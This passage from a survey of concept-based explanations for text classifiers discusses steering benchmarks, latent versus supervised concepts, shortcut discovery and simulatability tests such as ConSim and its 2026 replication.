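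The classifier in the last row also explains nothing about the fine-tuned detector, because it is a separate classifier built on a different model's hidden states. Only the classifier in the third row could serve as an explanation. Its scores fall on unfamiliar text much as the detector's do, as a faithful copy's should. But Dugan and colleagues trained it on the true labels rather than the detector's predictions, and similar AUROC doesn't guarantee that the two classifiers agree on individual texts or use the same evidence.

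### Good detectors with little influence

AxBench separately tested whether vectors influence the model. Wu and colleagues added each vector to Gemma's hidden states while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model scored each answer on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, with a combined score from 0 to 2.

The linear classifier's vectors, which had been among the best detectors, scored only 0.10 on steering. Unmodified autoencoder units scored 0.17 and the units selected with labels scored 0.16, so selecting better units for detection did not improve steering. Difference in means scored 0.24, ReFT-r1 scored 0.54, and putting an instruction in the prompt scored 0.89.

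A vector can detect a concept without influencing the output because detection needs only a correlation. Suppose reviews that praise the acting also tend to mention actors' names. A vector that responds to names would detect praise for the acting quite well, but adding it to the hidden state might only produce more names.

Steering scores also depend heavily on the set-up. Scherbakov and colleagues used a similar score for their difference-in-means vectors and reported averages of 1.18 to 1.27 for three models, about five times AxBench's figure. But their prompts were already about the concept's theme, so the answer could express the concept without straying from the question. They also reported the best combination of layer and strength for each model.

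Even successful steering doesn't show that a model used the concept for a particular prediction. Adding a large amount of the concept "praise for the acting" might make the classifier label any review positive, including one it had already labelled positive because of its length.

### The case for latent methods

Peng and colleagues accept that latent methods are often worse when the concept is known in advance. They argue that the negative results all come from tasks where a researcher names a concept and the method has to detect it or steer towards it. Latent methods are more useful when the researcher is trying to find the concept. It may be a familiar one. For example, everyone knows what surprise is, but an editor may not know that it makes people click on headlines.

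An autoencoder can suggest specific concepts that a list made in advance would probably leave out. The news classifier studied by Kerrigan and colleagues, for example, had units for Nintendo consoles, hostages and emotions about the economy.

A unit also doesn't have to be as accurate to be useful for discovery. If a unit for praise of the acting responds to only half of the relevant reviews, it is a poor detector, but a researcher can still recognise the idea from its examples. The researcher can then label the reviews directly and check whether praise for the acting predicts the outcome, without using the unit again. If it doesn't, the researcher has lost some time but can leave the concept out of the explanation.

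Peng and colleagues support this with their earlier work on generating hypotheses from text. They trained an autoencoder on text embeddings, selected units that predicted an outcome such as clicks on a headline, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic models or word sequences did, and raters found the hypotheses more helpful. These results directly support discovery, but they concern patterns in datasets, and a classifier trained on such a dataset might not use the same patterns.

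Lists of labelled concepts can also be long, but they still reflect what the researchers who compiled them were looking for. Scherbakov and colleagues, for example, chose their 1,036 pairs for relevance to AI safety and alignment.

### An unexpected full stop

Kantamneni and colleagues found a good test of this argument. One of their 113 tasks was to distinguish human text from ChatGPT text, and a single autoencoder unit did so with an AUROC of 0.82. But the unit responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. They then found that the AI texts in the dataset ended more often in a full stop, and the human texts more often in a space.

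A list of concepts would miss this kind of cue, because someone choosing concepts for AI-written text might think of formal language or repetition, but probably not of the last character. The latent unit led the researchers to a flaw in the dataset that could make a classifier look better than it is.

The discovery didn't require an autoencoder, though. Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary logistic regression classifier, trained on the same task, over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. But they already knew what to look for from the autoencoder unit, so it is less clear that they would have noticed the pattern otherwise. The classifier also combines all its evidence into one direction, while an autoencoder can separate several cues. If the AI texts had also been longer and more polite, the classifier's strongest tokens might have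 revealed only the punctuation.

A second case concerns wrong labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One autoencoder unit appeared to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where its activation conflicted with CoLA's labels looked ungrammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 sentences, and their majority vote differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them.

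Logistic regression again identified many of the same mistakes. On the sentences where the language models disagreed with the labels, the single unit agreed with the language models more often than logistic regression did, which made it useful for finding suspicious labels. But the unit and logistic regression had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the unit must have done worse on the sentences where the language models agreed with the labels.

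Neither case shows what a deployed text classifier used. One could test the full-stop cue by removing the final full stop from AI texts, adding one to human texts and checking whether the predictions change. Kantamneni and colleagues don't report this test.

### Finding shortcuts without latent concepts

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) includes such a test in a method that needs neither latent concepts nor a list made by people. A language model reads 5,000 training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might be shortcuts. It writes each pattern as a short true-or-false check in code, such as whether a sentence contains the word "never". The method keeps patterns associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

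It then checks whether the classifier uses each pattern. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. If the probability of the associated label falls significantly after the edits, the method counts the classifier as relying on the pattern.

For classifiers trained on MNLI, the method confirmed that BERT used 9 of 10 patterns and RoBERTa only 6. BERT relied on patterns associated with contradiction that RoBERTa ignored, although both learned from the same data. On film-review sentiment, the method found that the classifier used none of the patterns. A pattern's presence in the data is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it, whether an autoencoder or a language model found the pattern.

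These results weaken the claim that discovery needs latent concepts. The full-stop cue, the best example here for that claim, would take one line of code to express. But a language model still has to generate the pattern, and many concepts are hard to write as code. Sarcasm and praise for the acting have no reliable surface pattern, so an autoencoder might find them when UNMASK can't. The most informative comparison would be to run both methods on a classifier with several planted shortcuts, some simple and some abstract, and count how many each finds.

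### Differences between the two kinds of method

| | Supervised concepts | Latent concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | Examples with and without each concept, which language models can now write cheaply | None to find concepts, but often some to match a unit to a named concept |
| Model access | Hidden states, and gradients for TCAV; concept bottlenecks also require training a model | Hidden states; some methods also run the rest of the model during training |
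| Coverage | Only concepts that somebody listed | Includes concepts nobody listed, but may miss others and can vary between training runs |
| Readability | The name is clear, but the vector may represent something else the examples share | Varies widely; descriptions can be vague, incomplete or wrong |
| Faithfulness evidence | Directional derivatives, removal and some tests against known effects, with mixed results | Removal and reconstruction, but hardly any tests against known effects of named concepts |
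| Typical failure | The cue that drives the prediction isn't on the list | The concept is split between units, or the reader picks the wrong unit for it |

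## Testing whether explanations help someone predict the model

A concept can have a clear name and a large effect on a classifier without helping anyone predict the classifier's output. Simulatability tests directly measure whether explanations help with this prediction. A simulator, which can be a person or a language model, sees explanations of some of the classifier's predictions and then tries to predict its output on new texts. The score is the share of new texts on which the simulator's prediction matches the classifier's output, whether or not that output is correct.

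### The protocol

Poché and colleagues divide the test in *ConSim* into three phases:

1. In the initial phase, the simulator reads a description of the task. It may also see global explanations, such as the most important concepts for each class.
2. In the learning phase, it sees example texts with the model's predictions, with or without a local explanation of each one.
3. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the model's outputs on new texts and gets no explanations.

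The baseline is how accurately people predict the model without explanations. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of image classifiers in a similar way with 1,150 people and divided the accuracy with explanations by the accuracy without them. A rise from 60% to 72%, for example, would give a score of 1.2. One group saw uninformative pictures instead of explanations, which helps rule out the possibility that any extra material would have improved people's predictions.

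The last phase has no explanations because an explanation of a prediction usually reveals the prediction. A simulator that sees "praise for the acting: +0.6 towards positive" can answer "positive" without understanding the classifier. Colin and colleagues point out that any explanation that reveals the prediction would get a perfect score. Without explanations, the simulator has to apply what it learned from earlier examples.

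The cases the model gets wrong matter most because the simulator can often get the others right by doing the task itself. Suppose a film-review classifier is right 90% of the time. A simulator that knows nothing about the classifier but judges every review correctly will agree with it 90% of the time. If the classifier instead got half of the test reviews wrong, the same simulator would score only 50%. To do better, it has to predict the classifier's mistakes. For example, it might learn that the classifier gives too much weight to acting, and so predict "positive" for "The leads are wonderful, but I wanted my money back."

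Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, were the first to combine these precautions. They tested five explanation methods, none of them concept-based in the sense used here, on students who had taken a computer science or statistics course. On film reviews, the students predicted 63% of the model's outputs correctly before seeing explanations. The explanations changed this by −1.9 to +3.8 percentage points, depending on the method, and no change was statistically significant. The students' ratings of the explanations also didn't predict whether they would answer correctly, which is another reason for caution about LACOAT's favourable ratings.

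### ECO-Concept's test with people

Sun and colleagues ran a prediction test of ECO-Concept, the bottleneck model whose concepts they refined using feedback from a language model. They recruited 24 people online and used 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles, with three people answering each question. Participants first classified the texts without explanations. They then saw one method's explanations, predicted the model's outputs and rated their confidence.

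| Explanation | Beer: accuracy | Beer: confidence | News: accuracy | News: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| ConceptSHAP | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| COCKATIEL | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

ECO-Concept had the highest accuracy on both tasks, but each method's accuracy is based on about 60 answers, so its lead over COCKATIEL is one answer on beer and two on news. On beer, people were slightly less confident with ECO-Concept's explanations than with none, although Sun and colleagues write that the explanations increase people's trust in the predictions. COCKATIEL's explanations raised accuracy on beer by 16 points while confidence fell, so confidence is a poor measure of whether an explanation helped.

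The design departs from the protocol in ways that make the accuracies hard to interpret. Participants could see the explanation of the prediction they had to guess, including how much each concept contributed to each class. ECO-Concept's final layer adds up these contributions to make its prediction, so a careful reader could often work out the answer without learning anything about other texts. Sun and colleagues also chose texts on which every model was right 80% to 90% of the time, so a participant who always gave the true label would have scored in that range.

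The methods didn't all explain the same model either. ECO-Concept and ProtoTEx are classifiers that explain their own predictions, while COCKATIEL and ConceptSHAP explained a RoBERTa classifier. Some of the differences may therefore reflect how predictable each classifier was on these 20 texts. The test shows that people could usually tell from ECO-Concept's explanations what it had predicted, which is a useful minimum for an explanation, but not that they could predict its output on new texts.

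### How ConSim compares methods

Comparing many methods, models and datasets in human studies is expensive. Poché and colleagues instead used language models as simulators, and ran more than 23,000 tests with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. They repeated part of the comparison with Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

They used four datasets: short biographies labelled with one of ten professions, film reviews from IMDB, film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and tweets labelled with emotions. The five models to be explained were DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), T5, a modified version of each, and Llama 3 8B. The modified versions had an extra ReLU, as COCKATIEL's classifier does, so that non-negative factorisation would work on them.

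The five ways of extracting concepts were non-negative factorisation, a sparse autoencoder, ICA, PCA and singular value decomposition (SVD), which is similar to PCA but doesn't subtract the average hidden state first. One baseline gave no explanation, and another treated each number in the hidden state as a concept.

Each test used 40 texts, 20 for learning and 20 for evaluation. The classifier had misclassified half of the 40. The simulator received only concepts that made up more than 5% of the total importance for some class. Symbols from "−−" to "++" showed the direction and size of each concept's effect.

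In a published prompt for the biographies, the concepts that counted towards "dentist" included one with the words "dentistry", "dental" and "teeth", and another with "patel", "bangalore", "delhi" and "india". The first adds little, because any language model already associates those words with dentists. The second could help the simulator predict a mistake by the classifier, such as labelling an Indian physician as a dentist.

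Scores from different datasets or models aren't comparable, because some classifiers are easier to predict than others. Poché and colleagues therefore treated each setting as a vote, using a method for ranking election candidates named after Arthur Copeland. For methods *i* and *j*, they calculated

*P*(*i*, *j*) = 100% × (settings where *i* scores higher + ½ × ties) / all shared settings.

A method's rank depends on how many others it beats or ties with (*P* of at least 50%). If method A scores higher than B in six of ten settings, ties in two and loses in two, *P* is 70% and A beats B. The size of the differences doesn't matter, so A could beat B with only one more correct prediction in each of those six settings.

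### ConSim's ranking

The table gives the ranks with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator.

| Method | All settings | Biographies | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative factorisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| ICA | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Single numbers as concepts | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| No explanation | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| PCA | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
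| SVD | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Non-negative factorisation ranked first on every dataset, and PCA and SVD did worse overall than giving no explanation. Poché and colleagues attribute this difference to PCA and SVD packing information into as few dimensions as possible, while the better methods use concepts that are active in fewer texts or can't be negative.

Non-negative factorisation ranked first overall, but it could run only on the two modified models. On the modified DistilBERT, the individual numbers in the hidden state ranked above it. These numbers did better on both modified models than on the other three, perhaps because removing negative values makes each number easier to describe with a short list of words.

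PCA's rank also depends on the setting. It ranked above no explanation on biographies, and just above no explanation with all three simulators in the smaller comparison. On IMDB, PCA did no better than no explanation, and only non-negative factorisation did.

ConSim also compared two ways of displaying a concept. The first listed the five words that activate it most, plus the five that activate it least if its activations can be negative. In the second, OpenAI's o1 model proposed concept labels with example sentences, and each concept received the label whose sentences activated it most. The word lists ranked first on every dataset, while o1's labels ranked below giving no explanation on IMDB. But o1 proposed its labels without seeing what activated the concepts, so a concept that matched none of them still received the closest one. The result is therefore stronger evidence against labels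 proposed in this way than against descriptions written from a concept's own examples.

Methods with higher simulatability also tended to score better on faithfulness measures and produce simpler explanations. This pattern may not hold for people. In Colin and colleagues' study of image explanations, none of the faithfulness measures predicted which explanations would help participants.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

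ConSim's case for replacing people with language models relies mainly on *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which repeated one human study with seven language models as the participants. The study compared two kinds of explanation for an app that judged, for instance, whether someone had drunk too much to drive. The two best language models reproduced six of its nine statistical results. They did best on predicting the app's output, the task relevant here, and worst on confidence. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it comes from a single study and none of the explanations used latent concepts.

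In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people and a language model to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. When people could read GPT-4's explanation of a related answer, their accuracy rose from 61% to 63%, while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. The language model's predictions matched the people's only about 60% of the time.

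Poché and colleagues acknowledge in *ConSim* that nobody has shown that human simulators would produce the same ranking. The similar rankings from GPT-4o-mini and the two Gemini models don't show that humans would agree, since language models may share ways of answering that people don't use.

### The 2026 replication

Some of the same researchers later repeated the comparison in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026). They kept three of the four datasets, replaced the tweet dataset with another emotion dataset, and added AG News and GoEmotions, which has 28 emotion labels. For biographies and GoEmotions, each test used three classes that are easy to confuse. They explained one publicly available classifier per dataset and used Qwen-3.5-9B as the main simulator.

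These classifiers' hidden states had negative values, so the researchers used semi-non-negative factorisation, which allows negative numbers in the concepts' directions but not in their strengths. They also used 50 random selections of texts per setting and averaged the scores in groups of five, so each score in the analysis covers 100 predictions instead of 20.

A reconstruction of the original prompts gave broadly the same ranking. The sparse autoencoder came first, followed by ICA and semi-non-negative factorisation. All three ranked above no explanation, and PCA and SVD were again near the bottom. A revised prompt that asked for one prediction at a time raised most scores and swapped the second and third places. Word lists also did better than descriptions written by a language model in five of the six kinds of concept prompt.

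### Simulators that do the task themselves

The replication also confirmed a problem found in 2025. GPT-4o-mini had done about equally well with and without explanations when it was given the real class names, and Poché and colleagues suspected that it was not using the concepts. In the replication, simulators given only the task description and class names, with no examples or explanations, scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

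To see why that is high, let *a* be the simulator's agreement with the classifier on texts the classifier got right, and *e* its agreement on texts the classifier got wrong. Each group makes up half of the texts, so

score = (*a* + *e*) / 2.

A score of 0.7 means that the simulator matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, because *a* + *e* = 1.4 and *a* can't be more than 1. With 100 texts, that is at least 20 of the 50 errors. If the simulator agreed with only 90% of the correct predictions, it must have matched half of the errors.

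The simulator did this without any information about the classifier. Probably the same texts mislead both, or the dataset's label is wrong and both disagree with it. A high score can therefore come from the simulator's similarity to the classifier rather than from the explanations.

Explanations changed the scores only slightly. With Qwen, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 as simulators, concept explanations generally added one to three percentage points. Highlighted words added less, and written justifications didn't reliably improve the scores. With Llama-3.1-8B, all three kinds of explanation lowered the average score. The simulators' predictions were the same in 77% to 90% of cases across prompts, including the one with only class names.

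The clearest case is IMDB, where every simulator without learning examples matched the true labels more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier only about half the time, as expected from a simulator that simply judges the reviews. Telling the simulator to reproduce a classifier's output, even where it disagreed with the classifier, didn't help and generally lowered scores.

The quality of the concepts also made surprisingly little difference. In a test with the classes "dentist", "physician" and "surgeon", the sparse autoencoder's main concept for "dentist" had words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". SVD's main concept had "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", and counted against the class. The average score was 0.712 with both methods.

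These results could mean that the concepts contained little that would help predict the classifier, or that the simulators didn't use what was there. The largest gains came on GoEmotions, where classes such as anger and annoyance are hard to tell apart. This suggests that simulators use explanations more when they can't easily do the task alone, but many of the explanations may still have been uninformative.

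### Explanations that reveal the hidden names

ConSim replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that a simulator that recognises a surgeon's biography still has to work out which label means surgeon. In the 2025 experiments, explanations clearly helped only when the class names were replaced in this way.

Poché and colleagues showed in the replication that explanations can help here for the wrong reason. They added a baseline called classes-as-concepts, in which each concept is simply a class. If "Class_0" has the important concept "surgeon", the simulator learns what the label means and can go back to doing the task itself, without learning anything about how the classifier decides.

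This baseline beat every real method when the names were hidden. Its average score was 0.022 higher than the sparse autoencoder's and 0.138 higher than the score without explanations. When the names were visible, its score was only 0.002 higher than without explanations, because it added no new information.

A label key can raise a simulator's score even if the simulator predicts none of the classifier's errors. Consider a classifier that is right on half of the texts and has three equally common classes with hidden names. Random guessing scores 33% on average. A simulator that has the key and classifies every text correctly scores 50%, because it matches the classifier whenever the classifier is right. The gain is 17 points with three classes and would be 40 points with ten.

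The sparse autoencoder's gain over no explanation was about 0.116 (0.138 − 0.022), or 84% of the gain from the key alone. Its word lists for professions contain many clues to the class names, so leakage could account for all of this gain. The scores can't show whether the simulator also learned something about the classifier from the concepts.

Hiding class names inside the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because "teeth" points to dentists almost as clearly as "dentist" does. The test also favours the least informative concepts, such as COCKATIEL's "the worst movie", which would make the model's prediction very easy to guess.

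### Recommendations and limits

Poché and colleagues make five recommendations for future tests:

- Use more texts that the classifier got wrong. If it erred on 80% of them, a simulator that always gives the true label would score only 20%.
- Include classes-as-concepts or a similar baseline, so that a method gets no credit for merely revealing the classes.
- Use several simulators, report their results separately and give preference to the better ones.
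- Repeat the test with enough selections of texts for stable estimates, and report the size of differences as well as their significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't solve from what it already knows.

The last recommendation may matter most, since it addresses both shortcuts. For example, one could train a classifier to label any review that mentions a month as positive. A simulator couldn't guess this rule from the class names, and a key matching the hidden names to the real ones wouldn't reveal it either. The researchers didn't run such a test, and they think the simulators had almost certainly seen the study's tasks during training or knew enough to solve them.

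They also used only simulators with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not hold for larger models. A stronger simulator might make better use of an explanation, but it might also do the task so well without one that the explanation helps less. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved a weaker language model's predictions about twice as much as a stronger one's.

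### What remains of ConSim's ranking

The best-supported finding is that non-negative or semi-non-negative factorisation, sparse autoencoders and ICA rank above PCA and SVD, which held with different classifiers, prompts and simulators. The order within the top group is much less certain. Non-negative factorisation originally ranked first, but the replication tested only semi-non-negative factorisation, which did not.

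Even the division into groups may matter little in practice. In the replication with visible class names, the sparse autoencoder beat each of the other extraction methods in 60% to 66% of comparisons, but its average lead was 0.013 to 0.018, or fewer than two predictions in a hundred. The differences were larger when class names were hidden, but leakage affects those results. A method's rank is therefore weak evidence that its explanations would help a person understand a classifier.

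The tests also can't show whether latent or supervised concepts are more useful, because they compared latent methods only with each other. ConSim and its replication cover methods that find concepts without labels. Sun and colleagues trained supervised bottleneck models on the beer reviews, but compared only the models' accuracy and left them out of the prediction test.

The protocol would work for supervised concepts too. A concept activation vector has a name, and its directional derivative could serve as its importance for each class. But when class names are hidden, a concept named "legal work" would reveal which label meant attorney. Supervised methods could then score higher just because their names are clearer, so this comparison would need the classes-as-concepts baseline even more.
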